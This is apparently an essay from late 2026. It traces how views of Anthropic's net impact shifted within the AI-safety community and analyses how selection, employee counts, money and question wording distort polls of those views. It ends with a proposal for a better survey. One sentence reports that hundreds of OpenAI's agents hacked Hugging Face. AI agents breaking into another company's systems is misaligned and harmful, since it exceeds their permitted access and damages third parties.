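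Anthropic's losses from these acts are evidence that its leaders mean what they say, but they don't measure how much good the acts did. Neither list includes the factors that matter most in most people's assessments, such as how much the company has sped up the AI race or how dangerous its rivals would be without it. Neither side won over Mowshowitz, who published the exchange. A week after condemning the draft bill, he wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

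### The alarm of autumn 2026

*Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described how Coxon's resignation in September set off a surge of public attention to AI risk. The resignation also prompted Joe Benton to explain why he had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety and that his warning was "not about one particular company". Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had not had an incident that severe, but Benton thought this was partly luck.

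He gave no verdict on the company's net impact, but his remark about luck weakens one argument for Anthropic. Much of the case for the company depends on its being substantially safer than its competitors.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) appealed on 8 October to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He said he had long played down the dangers, believing what he needed to believe to continue with work he loved, until ChatGPT made that impossible. He saw real reasons to stay at a lab, such as better information and resources, and did not want to judge those who stayed. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of releasing the next model.

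Bengio also rejected the argument behind Anthropic's "calculated bet." He wrote that each American company believes it must be first because only it will deploy the technology morally, and that together they say China must not win. He answered that no company and neither country is prepared to build AI safely, and he did not expect enough regulation in time. As an alternative, he offered LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but he said it lacked time and people.

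The letter was therefore partly a recruitment appeal. It named no lab as worse than the rest, so a reader could follow its advice about where to work and still believe that Anthropic had improved the industry. A shorter EA Forum post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, had made a similar appeal earlier, but only about Anthropic. The concerns it raised included conflict, extreme concentration of power and well-meaning people locking in their own values. Bengio made the idea far more prominent, but he had changed his own mind about AI several years before.

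On 18 November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's share offering, critics released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, announced that it had signed the statement.

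About 90 people signed the statement, perhaps a quarter of whom work mainly on catastrophic risk from AI. Nate Soares, Mikhail Samin and the founders of Pause AI had opposed Anthropic or all frontier labs for years. Max Tegmark also signed, four months after his institute had again ranked Anthropic first for safety. Other signatories include Steven Pinker, a former prime minister of Nepal, several mathematicians and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI progress. The signatories did not share an estimate of Anthropic's effect on existential risk.

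### People who changed their minds

The clearest reversal on net impact is in Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. They quit around the end of August 2026, partly because they "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". After three months of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, Zarkesh found Anthropic's net impact "hard to justify".

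Zarkesh thinks Anthropic accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers strong models to copy, and pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. They worry even more that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has hindered cooperation. Anthropic justifies its speed by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh felt the same pressure. As competitors came to share many of Anthropic's concerns, Zarkesh found it harder to avoid the thought that work they had been proud of might have made the world worse.

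Some arithmetic shows how better rivals can turn a verdict around. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first to superintelligence, that the risk is 5 points lower if it is, and that its effect on the race adds 1.5 points. Its net benefit is 0.4 × 5 − 1.5 = 0.5 points. Now let its rivals become more careful and close half the gap. If they would have done so anyway, the sum is

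0.4 × 2.5 − 1.5 = −0.5 points,

and Anthropic has become harmful without any change in its own behaviour. But if the rivals improved *because* of Anthropic, it deserves credit for the 2.5 points of lower risk in the 60% of cases where one of them comes first. The net benefit is then

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2.5 − 1.5 = 2 points.

So it matters a great deal why the rivals changed their position. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents and doing an enormous amount to raise awareness of the risks, which suggests that some of the improvement should count in Anthropic's favour.

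In the letter, Zarkesh judged what Anthropic has done so far negatively but did not ask it to close. They praised its recent decisions to admit outside evaluators, delay a major training run and move capabilities researchers to safety work. They believe it is now extremely well placed to improve the course of AI if it learns to trust its competitors enough to agree on a common pace.

The blogger awestover moved the other way in 2025, deciding that their past criticism of Anthropic had been a mistake. They had objected that Amodei put the chance of extinction at around 25% and was building superintelligence anyway. They still thought his actions were inconsistent with his beliefs, but were now glad that he was open about those beliefs. They reasoned that punishing people for such inconsistency pushes them to adopt false beliefs that fit their actions. This is partly a change of mind about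 how to treat Anthropic rather than about its effects.

A commenter on Samin's critique wrote that effective altruists and LessWrong users had supported OpenAI and "were fooled once", then supported Anthropic and "were fooled twice". The commenter said Anthropic had gone from "probably well-intentioned" to "shamelessly evil" and blamed human nature, arguing that almost anyone would give in to the prospect of billions of dollars. Another user thought most people would not do the same, so it should be possible to talk most researchers out of capabilities work. In this user's view, the community had failed by not spotting the exceptions before giving them money and talent. The first commenter wrote as "we", describing the community, and did not say what they had personally thought of Anthropic in 2021.

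### Soured, split or just louder

The table lists these changes alongside the events of the period. A dash means that no change of verdict was found, though there may have been one.

| Period | Event | Recorded change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Entry into the AI race, first Claude | An EA Forum user loses trust | Against |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | Habryka's worry becomes a verdict of harm | Against |
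| 2024 | SB 1047 | – | |
| 2025 | Long critiques; Carlsmith joins | awestover regrets past criticism | For |
| From late 2025 | Samin's critique | A commenter says the community was "fooled twice" | Against |
| Early 2026 | Weaker scaling policy | One of several reasons Zarkesh gives | Against |
| 2026 | Mythos delay, Pentagon dispute | – | |
| Autumn 2026 | Resignations, calls to slow down | Zarkesh finds the net impact hard to justify | Against |

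Four of the five people moved against Anthropic, which is consistent with opinion having worsened. But this is weak evidence, because if each person had been equally likely to move either way, at least four would have moved against it about 19% of the time (6/32). The count probably also overstates the shift, since people who leave the company disappointed have a reason to publish a letter, while people who warm to it may take a job there and say less in public. In the only repeated expert assessment, the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic's grade rose slightly after 2024 and has not fallen since, though the index grades safety practices rather than net impact.

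There is better evidence that critics became more negative about Anthropic than that supporters became more enthusiastic. In 2023 Habryka still thought the company's plan might work if its leaders were trustworthy, and nobody who replied to Miller called the company evil. By 2025 some people were calling it evil, while others in the same discussions considered it strongly net positive. Any change among supporters is harder to establish because few of them wrote down how good they thought the company was in 2021, when hardly anyone was asking them to defend it.

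Critics certainly became more vocal, and this alone could make support appear to collapse. If 60 people in a group of 100 favour Anthropic and 40 oppose it, and one in twenty on each side says so publicly, there are three favourable statements and two hostile ones. If the critics then become three times as likely to speak, there are six hostile statements, and the visible share of support falls from 60% to 33% without anyone changing their mind. The MisAnthropic Statement looks much like this, since many of its signatories from the safety community were already critics.

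That explanation doesn't fit Zarkesh or the disillusioned EA Forum user, who had trusted the company, or Habryka, who had not made up his mind. Most plausibly, critics became much louder and harsher, and some people who had given Anthropic the benefit of the doubt stopped doing so. How much this changed the average view is unknown.

Critics also came to expect more of Anthropic. The commenter who responded to Claude 3 in March 2024 wanted Anthropic to keep competing but call for a pause and seek agreements with other labs. Amodei's call in autumn 2026 for an industry-wide slowdown met much of this demand, but critics such as Soares were still dissatisfied. A critic could also reasonably ask more of a trillion-dollar company than of the Anthropic of 2024.

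## How selection and wording distort the picture

Louder critics can distort a poll just as they distort a collection of public statements. Results also depend on who counts as a member of the community, what people stand to lose by answering, and how the question is worded. Some of these distortions favour Anthropic, others favour its critics, and several are large enough to reverse a majority.

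### Who bothers to vote

Let *p* be the true share of people who support Anthropic, *a* the share of supporters who vote, and *b* the share of critics who vote. The share of votes in the company's favour is then

observed share = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This formula gives the 33% in the previous section's example, where 60% of people support the company and critics are three times as likely to speak. In a community of 1,000, that could mean 2% of the 600 supporters cast 12 favourable votes and 6% of the 400 critics cast 24 hostile ones.

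A bigger turnout wouldn't necessarily help. With response rates of 20% and 60%, 360 people would vote and the result would still be 33%. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, which is easier to see with odds:

observed odds = true odds × *a*/*b*.

In the example, the true ratio of supporters to critics is 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by one third gives 0.5, or one supporter for every two critics.

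The same formula shows how uneven turnout has to be to overturn a result. In the EA Forum's policy poll of August 2025, 23 of the 39 voters favoured at least a conditional pause. If people with that view were 1.44 times as likely to vote as everyone else (23 ÷ 16), the forum's readers were evenly split. A gap of that size is easy to believe, since someone who wants a pause has more reason to open a post about slowing down AI. An even split would produce an 80% majority only if one side were four times as likely to vote.

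Selection bias probably skews polls on open forums against Anthropic, because people who think a company is endangering everyone have a stronger motive to vote than people who find it mildly useful. At an invited event, the bias can favor Anthropic instead, which was part of the dispute over the 2026 summit.

Chance adds a further error. Ten of the same 39 voters, or 26%, wanted some form of pause immediately. Even if they had been a random sample of readers, the usual 95% margin of error would be

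1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 39) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points either way. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 40%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 820 votes, and that would do nothing about the difference between *a* and *b*.

### What correction can achieve

A poll can mislead when the people who reply differ from those who don't. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won in a landslide. The political scientist Peverill Squire later found that the magazine would have picked the right winner if everyone it wrote to had answered.

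A low response rate does not always ruin a survey. In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compared 59 studies and found that the response rate alone was a poor guide to the size of the error. Results are skewed when people's reasons for responding are connected with their answers, as they almost certainly are in a poll on Anthropic.

The standard remedy is to give more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Before the 2012 presidential election, Wei Wang and colleagues polled Xbox users, 93% of whom were men, and after adjustment their estimates were in line with those of leading forecasters. The Pew Research Center had less success in 2018 with ordinary opt-in online polls, where even the best adjustment removed only about 30% of the error.

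The Xbox researchers knew from exit polls roughly how many women and older people vote. Nobody has comparable figures for the AI safety community, because people disagree about who belongs to it. Weighting by employer would also fail if critics at every employer were more likely than their colleagues to answer the poll. To correct for that, a pollster would already need to know how many supporters each group contains, which is what the poll was meant to measure.

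### Whether employees count

Habryka estimated that about 55% of effective altruism's safety talent, weighted by ability, works at Anthropic. If he is right, the company's staff make up a majority of that part of the community. When he instead listed organisations and their full-time safety staff, Anthropic's share was even higher, though he thought this method overcounted.

Other ways of counting give much smaller numbers. In a separate discussion, someone who hires for METR listed from memory 30 Anthropic employees with several years' experience in technical safety, and guessed that there were about as many again who were less certain or less typical cases. By comparison, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 489 full-time-equivalent staff at 45 organisations in non-technical AI safety alone. Habryka was weighting people by ability and included non-technical staff, so these figures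 don't refute him, but they show how much the answer depends on the definition.

The table shows how this can affect a poll. It assumes, using invented numbers, that the community has 1,000 members outside Anthropic, that 35% of them call the company net positive, and that 85% of Anthropic's employees do.

| Anthropic employees who count as members | Number | Approval in the whole community |
|---|---|---|
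| None | 0 | 35% |
| Experienced technical safety researchers | about 60 | 38% |
| Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" by 28 July 2026 | 533 | 52% |
| All staff | about 5,600 | 77% |

In the table, a clear majority against the company becomes a large majority for it without anyone changing their mind. Weighting by ability has the same effect as adding people. If employees made up 55% of the total, approval would be 0.55 × 85% + 0.45 × 35%, or about 63%.

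Excluding Anthropic employees from a poll favours the critics. If a field of 1,000 people is evenly split and 200 of the supporters take jobs at Anthropic because they believe in it, 300 supporters and 500 critics remain outside, so approval among them is 38%. A poll that excludes staff would then show a majority against Anthropic only because the company had hired some of its supporters. Including employees favours Anthropic, since they own shares and work among people who also chose to join. It is more honest to publish results both with and without them.

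### Reasons to keep quiet

Fear, financial interests and friendships also affect who answers polls. LessWrong's 2024 poll showed everyone's votes by name, so critics who hoped to work at Anthropic had a reason not to vote that supporters didn't have.

The secret non-disparagement agreements that Habryka revealed in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* restricted criticism most directly, though they probably affected few people. Sam McCandlish said Anthropic had put such terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. One person who left in June 2023 was never offered such an agreement. Someone who had handled severance letters at their own start-up said non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses were both standard.

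Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, who are more likely than others to have complaints. Suppose 100 people have left a company, and 40 of them are critical of it. If 20 of the 100, including 15 critics, have signed agreements not to criticize the company, then 25 of the 80 who can speak freely are critics. The visible share of critics is 31% instead of 40%.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised concerns about safety. Neel Nanda asked whether it would enforce them for everything else. Even after Anthropic released him from the terms, he said its position on other former employees was still unclear. Someone who thought Anthropic's lobbying had done harm might reasonably have wondered whether saying so counted as raising a safety concern.

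Money affects many more people. The co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). In March, when the company was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the figure at $37.8 billion. Even that was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had ever given away.

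The pledges are "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026), and their value depends on the share price. At $83 a share, each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.35 billion to the founders' pledge (112 ÷ 83). Anyone hoping for a grant from this money therefore has a small interest in Anthropic's commercial success and in staying on good terms with the people who will distribute it. Employees will also have money to give, and the company matches some of their donations by up to three to one.

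One EA Forum commenter said that people may hesitate to criticise Anthropic because their funders have ties to it, whether or not those funders would punish them. The same commenter worried that effective altruists might go easy on Anthropic and be especially hard on OpenAI.

The organisations that judge AI companies are in the most awkward position, because they may be funded by those companies' employees. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the latest version of Anthropic's scaling policy, has written that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the prospect that these employees will become the *main* funders of groups meant to oversee their employer. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.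 Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large labs. In March the Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees, but this evidently hasn't stopped either from speaking out.

The money could also change who is in the field. One critic, who considers Anthropic as reckless as OpenAI, predicted that the new donors would fund technical research that suits AI companies and squeeze out people like him. If a field began with 500 supporters and 500 critics, and grants doubled the number of supporters, approval would rise from 50% to 67%. An accurate survey would show that increase even if nobody had been persuaded.

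The effect of friendship is harder to measure. Dario Amodei once shared a house with Paul Christiano and Karnofsky, who is now married to Daniela Amodei. One EA Forum user complained that too many people in the movement live in group houses and go to parties with AI company employees. Calling a friend's work harmful is unpleasant, so this social pressure has probably mostly protected Anthropic from criticism. That protection may be weakening. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as losing allies who helped make it, and in some circles it may now take more courage to defend Anthropic than to attack it.

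### What critics stand to gain

Lightcone lost its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Habryka thinks punished people for speaking too openly. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Both have a grievance against people close to the company, though they may be right. Groups that campaign against frontier labs also depend on donors who find those labs alarming, and Bengio was recruiting for his own nonprofit when he urged researchers to leave.

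Interests do not always predict opinions. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought Samin's long critique of Anthropic was uncharitable, even though his interests would have led readers to expect him to welcome it. He disclosed that about two thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, that he was a friend of Habryka's, and that he had donated to Lightcone.

No critic of Anthropic has anything like $112 billion to give away, so money probably prevents more criticism than it produces. But conviction makes critics more eager to vote. These two effects multiply in the formula for the odds, so they can cancel out. If conviction makes critics three times as likely to vote as supporters, and caution then keeps two thirds of those critics away, *a* equals *b* and the poll gives the right answer by coincidence. Nobody has measured either effect, so even the direction of the combined error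 is uncertain.

### Many votes, few judgements

People often take their opinion of Anthropic from someone they trust. Buck Shlegeris thought that readers who tend to defer to him might at first approve of Alexander's defence of the company, then change their minds when they read criticism from him or someone like him. Habryka replied that most of effective altruism does not defer to Shlegeris, and that he thought Anthropic had more influence on the culture than anyone else.

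If Shlegeris is right about his readers, one comment from him could noticeably change the results of a poll of a few dozen people in less than a week.

Deference does not make a count of opinions wrong. If 60% of people support Anthropic because three writers they admire support it, then 60% support it. But the result is weaker evidence that the company does good. Suppose that any two voters' errors about Anthropic's impact have a correlation of *ρ*. Then *n* votes are worth as much as

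*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.2, 39 votes are worth about 4.5. A million votes would be worth just under five.

Someone with no time to study Anthropic's lobbying may do better to defer to someone who has. But if some voters deferred, the 39 votes reflect fewer than 39 separate investigations.

Karma has a different fault, since it gives established users' votes more weight. If ten newcomers each add one point to a comment and three established users each take off five, the comment ends at −5, although ten of the 13 voters liked it. Established users on LessWrong probably lean further towards MIRI's views than the wider community does, so scores there may be less favourable to Anthropic than an unweighted count would be. On the EA Forum, the weighting could well favour the company. Comments with high scores also get more readers, and therefore more votes.

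### One person, several answers

Wording can move a result from one extreme to the other even when everybody answers. Picture a researcher who thinks the world would be safer if nobody had founded Anthropic, because it made the race worse. The same researcher trusts it more than OpenAI and believes its safety staff do useful work. Now give three polls to 100 people who all think this way:

| Question | Their answer | Result for Anthropic |
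|---|---|---|
| Has Anthropic been net positive? | No | 0% |
| Is it better than its rivals? | Yes | 100% |
| Is it fine to work there? | Yes for safety jobs, no for capabilities jobs | Anything from 0% to 100% |

The third result depends on which job respondents have in mind. An Anthropic recruiter could honestly quote the second poll, and a protester could honestly quote the first. Confusing the five questions that people tend to mix up about the company is therefore a bigger problem than most of the errors above, because weighting the responses can't correct for asking the wrong question.

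Loaded adjectives cause similar trouble. Ngo objected that Samin's word "untrustworthy" was too vague to be useful, because readers couldn't tell whether Samin was comparing Anthropic with other labs, companies in general or people in general. Samin replied that a conclusion doesn't always need to be nuanced. That may be fair in an essay, where readers can check the evidence behind the conclusion. But in a poll, a voter who trusts Anthropic less than a close friend and one who trusts it less than OpenAI would both click "agree".

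How a poll handles undecided people also affects the reported result. If 30 people say yes, 25 say no and 45 are unsure, a supporter can report that 55% of those with an opinion favour Anthropic, and a critic can report that only 30% of the community does. If the poll has no "unsure" option, those 45 people have to guess or leave, and readers can't tell which they did.

### A better survey

The organisers of a better survey would start with a list of people and publish the rule for who is on it before sending anything out. The rule might cover everyone who spends at least half their working time on catastrophic risk from AI, whether at a nonprofit, university, funder or lab, and independent writers who have published a certain amount on the subject. A directory of organisations like the one behind *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* would be a good starting point. People will argue about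 the rule, but they can recalculate the result using their own rule if the organisers report each group separately, including Anthropic's employees.

Choosing a few hundred people at random and contacting them until they answer would be far more informative than sending everyone a link. Suppose 60% of those who reply are favourable in either case. If 30% of the people on a list of 1,000 have replied, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 88%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. If 90% of a random sample of 300 have replied, the share in that sample must be between 54% and 64%, and sampling error adds only about 5 points either way.

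Survey answers would have to be anonymous and should be collected by someone who neither receives nor expects money from Anthropic. METR's rules on donations are a reasonable model. Removing names isn't enough in such a small field, because a job title can identify a person on a team of eight, so the organisers should not publish results for very small groups. They should also ask whether people own shares in an AI company, have applied for a job at one, expect grants from its staff or have close friends there. If people with such ties answered differently from people without them, the difference would give only a rough idea of how much interests matter, because people also choose their jobs and friends partly based on their opinions.

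The questions should come separately, each with its alternative world spelled out. CaML worried that precise questions put people off, but no respondent has to answer every version. The organisers could randomly give half the sample a world in which the founders stayed at OpenAI, and the other half a world in which they left AI and safety-minded funders backed no lab. The difference between the two halves would show how much of the quarrel is about the counterfactual. A short questionnaire might ask each person:

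- how much better or worse the world is than the alternative described, with "unsure" as an option
- how confident they are
- whether Anthropic's closing now would make things better or worse
- whether they would advise a suitable friend to take a safety job there, and a capabilities job
- whose judgement they mainly rely on, if not their own

Asking Anthropic's employees what they would do may reveal more than asking what they think of its net impact. When the company had perhaps 40 to 80 machine learning researchers and engineers, one LessWrong user proposed surveying them anonymously. The main question was how likely they would be to stop building large models for two years, on full pay, if Dario Amodei asked them to and would fire them if they refused. A second version added that Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed to be one to three years from AGI. If many had answered "unlikely", that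 would have been a warning that the company might struggle to pause, whatever its staff thought of its net impact.

The organisers should ask the same people the same questions every year. With two separate random samples of 200, the margin of error on a change in approval is about 10 points. If the same 200 people answer twice, and 30 of them turn against Anthropic while 10 turn in its favour, approval falls by 10 points with a margin of error of about 6 points. The organisers could also ask the people who changed their minds why they did. They would have to keep surveying anyone who took a job at Anthropic or left the field, since losing those people would bring back the selection problem.

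A first round of the survey would be most useful this winter, because it would record what people thought of Anthropic before most of the money arrived. Pollard notes that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.
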